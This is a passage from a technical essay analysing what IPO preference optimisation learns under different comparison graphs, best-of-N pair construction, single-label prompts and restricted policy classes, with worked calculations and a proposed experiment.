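If w(i,j) is proportional to μ(i)μ(j), as it is for independent draws, the solution is the win rate divided by τ, plus a constant. For other weights, the solution is the least-squares fit to the pairs in the dataset. If the graph has separate pieces, the loss doesn't determine how much probability each piece gets. The unseen response y3 is a piece with one point.

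Take a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 70% of the time. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the responses tie and IPO returns the reference policy. If it never compares a and c, nothing contradicts the other two preferences. IPO can then fit both exactly:

v(a) − v(b) = v(b) − v(c) = 0.2/τ

With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, *a* gets 87% of the probability, *b* gets 12% and *c* gets under 2%, although people prefer *c* over *a* in 70% of comparisons.

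A few comparisons between a and c would help. If the dataset compares them a fraction f as often as each of the other pairs, both gaps become

(0.2/τ) (1 − f)/(1 + 2f)

At f = 0.1, the gaps are already a quarter smaller.

In this example, the scores happen to equal win rates against an opponent that always answers b, because the other two responses are compared only with b. If the dataset instead forms a longer chain, comparing only a with b, b with c, and c with d, the fitted scores depend only on those three preferences. For any choice of μ, at least one difference between win rates would also depend on a pair missing from the dataset. The fitted scores are therefore not, in general, win rates against any sampling distribution.

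### Pairing the best response with another

Developers often build pairs by generating N responses and choosing the best as the winner. The loser is either the worst response or one picked at random from the rest, much as in the two-response version of UltraFeedback (where N = 4). The winner and loser come from the same batch, so they aren't independent draws.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs when a hidden reward determines which response is best. In the simpler case it considers first, the loser is an independent draw from the base distribution that generated the responses. The fitted reward of a response is the log of the ratio of its probability of being the winner to its probability of being the loser, plus a constant. This reward ranks the responses correctly, and the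 differences between rewards grow roughly in proportion to N.

These results are for the Bradley–Terry loss, but a similar calculation works for IPO. Let q(i) be the share of i's appearances that are wins. If the winner and loser are independent, the Bradley–Terry reward is the log-odds of q(i), plus a constant. Setting the derivative of the IPO loss to zero makes IPO's score v(i) increase linearly with q(i). Both methods therefore give the same order, but IPO's scores stay bounded.

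In the pairs that developers use, the winner is always better than the loser. Unless the rewards are limited, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the winner's reward rises further above the loser's, so no finite rewards minimize it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for a convex and bounded class of reward functions, the fitted reward differences approach those of the independent cases as N grows, but they don't prove this for IPO.

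IPO does have a finite solution here. Suppose that everyone shares one strict ranking, each response is rare, and the loser is a random member of the rest of the batch. A response at percentile u is then the winner with density N u^(N−1), and the loser's percentile is uniform between 0 and u. For N above 2, solving the equations for v gives

v(u) − v(0) = (1/(2τ)) [ (N − 1)u^(N−1) / (1 + (N − 2)u^(N−1)) + log(1 + (N − 2)u^(N−1)) / (N − 2) ]

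When N = 2, the pair is two ordinary draws and the difference is u/τ, as the win-rate formula predicts. The table gives the differences in v in units of 1/τ.

| Responses generated per pair | Median minus worst | Best minus median | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.206 | 0.569 | 0.775 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

IPO still ranks the responses correctly, because v rises with u for every N. But the gaps between responses no longer match the differences in their win rates. At N = 4, training separates a median response from the worst one by less than half the amount the win-rate formula gives. At N = 16, it barely separates them, because a median response almost never wins.

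The total range also shrinks as N grows, whereas Pukdee and colleagues find that it widens for Bradley–Terry rewards with an independent loser. Their argument that a larger N helps by widening the gaps therefore doesn't apply to IPO with these pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues' other main point, that a larger N can make the reward harder to estimate from a limited sample, probably carries over to IPO. As N grows, the best response appears in more of the comparisons. With an independent loser, the comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best response. If the loser is instead an independent worst-of-N draw, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and worst responses. Pukdee and colleagues use a ratio of squared errors to measure how well the graph covers the comparisons of interest. This measure suits IPO's squared loss, but their accuracy bound applies only to Bradley–Terry.

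### Three labels on one prompt

The small ordered dataset that Azar and colleagues used, in which *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*, shows how a few labels can produce a win rate. Write x for h_π(a,b) and y for h_π(b,c), so that h_π(a,c) = x + y, and let c₀ = 1/(2τ) be the target for each record. The loss is

(x − c₀)² + (y − c₀)² + (x + y − c₀)²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2x + y = 2c₀ and x + 2y = 2c₀, so x = y = 1/(3τ). No record meets its target, because the adjacent gaps are too small and the gap between *a* and *c*, 2/(3τ), is too large. Each adjacent gap equals the difference between neighbouring win rates in this dataset, 1/3, divided by τ.

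Removing the comparison between *a* and *c* raises both adjacent gaps to 1/(2τ), because that comparison's target had kept them smaller. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the probability of *a* rises from about 45% to 51%, even though *a* won the removed comparison.

Azar and colleagues trained on the full dataset with one adjustable logit per response, using 18,000 steps of the Adam optimiser and ten random seeds. As the calculation predicts, when τ was large, the policy trained with IPO did not come close to putting all its probability on one response.

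"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also reports an experiment in which one response, *c*, never wins. According to the paper, DPO reduces the probability of *c* to zero at every τ, while IPO reduces it by an amount that depends on τ. The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result. Its only two records are *a* beating *b* and *b* beating *a*, so *c* never appears. The two records cancel, and both methods would stay at the reference policy.

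A missing record might explain the discrepancy. If *b* also beat *c* once, DPO would send the probability of *c* to zero, and IPO would give it about 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1, assuming a uniform reference. This would fit the paper's description, in which nobody compared *a* with *c*.

These experiments show that ordinary training can minimise the loss when there are three responses and no prompts. They don't test language models, where responses share parameters and most prompts have too little data to average over opponents. Azar and colleagues leave that to future work.

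### One label per prompt

When a prompt has only one labelled pair, as in many public datasets, the IPO loss for that prompt is zero when h_π(w,l) = 1/(2τ), whether nearly everyone would prefer the winner or only a minority would.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer i to j. With only these two responses and unlimited labels, IPO at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of i against j by about 2.7. With one label, a model that fits it exactly multiplies the odds by about 148 in favour of whichever response won, and 40% of the time this is the response most people like less. A developer trains on only one dataset, so the log-ratio can be far from the optimum even though it is right on average over many possible datasets.

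The model can therefore average over opponents only through parameters shared across prompts. A dataset might have 1,000 prompts, each with one polite reply and one blunt reply, where the polite reply is preferred on 700 of them. A model that memorises every label sets the log-ratio gap in favour of the polite reply to 1/(2τ) on those 700 prompts and −1/(2τ) on the other 300. A model that can learn only one preference for politeness across all prompts sets the gap to 0.2/τ everywhere, which is the win-rate optimum if these are the only two kinds of reply.

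The same thing can happen with more kinds of reply. One prompt might have a polite reply paired with a blunt one, and another might have a blunt reply paired with a joke. These pairs form a comparison graph of kinds of reply, even though no prompt has more than one pair. This works only if people's preferences between these kinds are similar across prompts and the network treats replies of the same kind alike.

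A model with lower training loss can be further from the win-rate optimum. A model that memorises the labels has a loss of zero, while one that learns the average has a loss of 0.21/τ². A network with billions of parameters may be able to memorise a typical preference dataset, so longer training could move it away from the optimum. Stopping early may preserve more of the averaging, but it can also leave the gaps smaller than they should be.

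### When the network can't reach the optimum

Sharing parameters also restricts which policies the network can represent. Hu and colleagues point out that DPO and IPO both rely on a formula for the best policy when there is no such restriction. They prove that, under a restriction, the policy that minimises DPO's loss can differ from the one that maximises the RLHF objective. In a small test, they added the same penalty on the policy to both objectives. The two solutions were almost identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew.

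Hu and colleagues suggest that IPO might have this problem, and a small example confirms it. Let μ and π_ref be uniform over three responses. Responses 1 and 2 tie, and each beats response 3 in 80% of comparisons, so the win rates are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the network can only change v in equal steps, so that v(1) − v(2) = v(2) − v(3). At τ = 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when each step is 1.5, while the objective is highest when each step is about 1.0. Minimizing the loss therefore gives response 1 a probability of 79%, compared with 67% when maximizing the objective.

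The loss weights each error by how often μ produces the pair, whereas the objective weights it by how often the policy gives the response. The weighting makes no difference if the policy can reach zero error, but otherwise the best policy under the loss differs from the best policy under the objective.

Some restrictions are harmless. If the network must give the same v to every reply of one kind, and μ equals π_ref, both routes lead to the average win rate for each kind. The polite and blunt replies are such a case, but we have no reason to expect a language model's restrictions to be so simple.

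Optimisation can be difficult even without a restriction. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that the gradient of IPO's loss can be arbitrarily large, because 1/(2τ) and the log-ratio of the reference probabilities have no upper limit. At τ = 0.01, for example, the target for every pair is 50, so training starts with a very large error on each pair.

### Evidence from language models

Pukdee and colleagues ran the most relevant controlled tests of sampling, although they trained Bradley–Terry reward models, not IPO policies. They generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used an existing reward model as the judge. They then trained a new reward model on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model, varying N and the number of pairs.

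Larger batches helped when there were few pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. With more pairs, small batches caught up. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10%, but this reversal did not appear on UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs may depend less on covering every comparison.

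They also kept N at 4 and changed how often responses of different quality appeared. On a safety dataset, making low-scoring responses more common improved accuracy most clearly, while making high-scoring ones more common reduced it substantially. Their explanation is that two responses are easier to tell apart when the base distribution often produces responses that rank between them. If all comparisons follow one shared ranking, the probability of drawing such a response equals IPO's difference in win rates, apart from the contribution of the two responses themselves. The result is therefore suggestive for IPO, but they measured how accurately a reward model ranked pairs, not how far a policy moved.

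The experiments that do train language models with IPO don't test whether each response's probability changes in line with its own win rate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* used IPO as a baseline for its own method on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the test data. The resulting win rate measures the policy as a whole, against answers that are usually better than a random draw from μ.

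Neither these experiments, nor the earlier summarisation experiments, nor the simulations by Chen and colleagues compare the log-ratios that IPO learns with measured win rates. A direct test could use about ten responses to each of several hundred prompts, and an automatic judge that gives a preference probability for every pair of responses to the same prompt (45 pairs for ten responses). Researchers would choose two sampling distributions, μ and μ', such that win rates against them rank some responses differently. They would then train one model on pairs of responses drawn independently from μ and another on pairs drawn independently from μ', with the same reference policy and τ.

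If training reaches the win-rate optimum, plotting h_π(i,k) against (s(i) − s(k))/τ should give a line with slope 1. Changing the sampling distribution from μ to μ' should change h_π(i,k) by the resulting change in s(i) − s(k), divided by τ.

The direct preference between i and k is the same in both runs, so a model that learned only direct preferences would not show this change. Repeating the test with one pair per prompt and with dozens would show how much averaging comes from the shared parameters. Testing on prompts held out of training would show whether the averaging extends to new questions.

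Anyone with an IPO-trained model and its training data can run an easier check by computing h_π(w,l) on the training pairs. If the model has memorised its labels, the values will be close to 1/(2τ) on every pair. At the win-rate optimum, with many rare responses and independent draws, the values would vary widely and their average would be at most 1/(3τ), reaching that limit only if all judges share one strict ranking.
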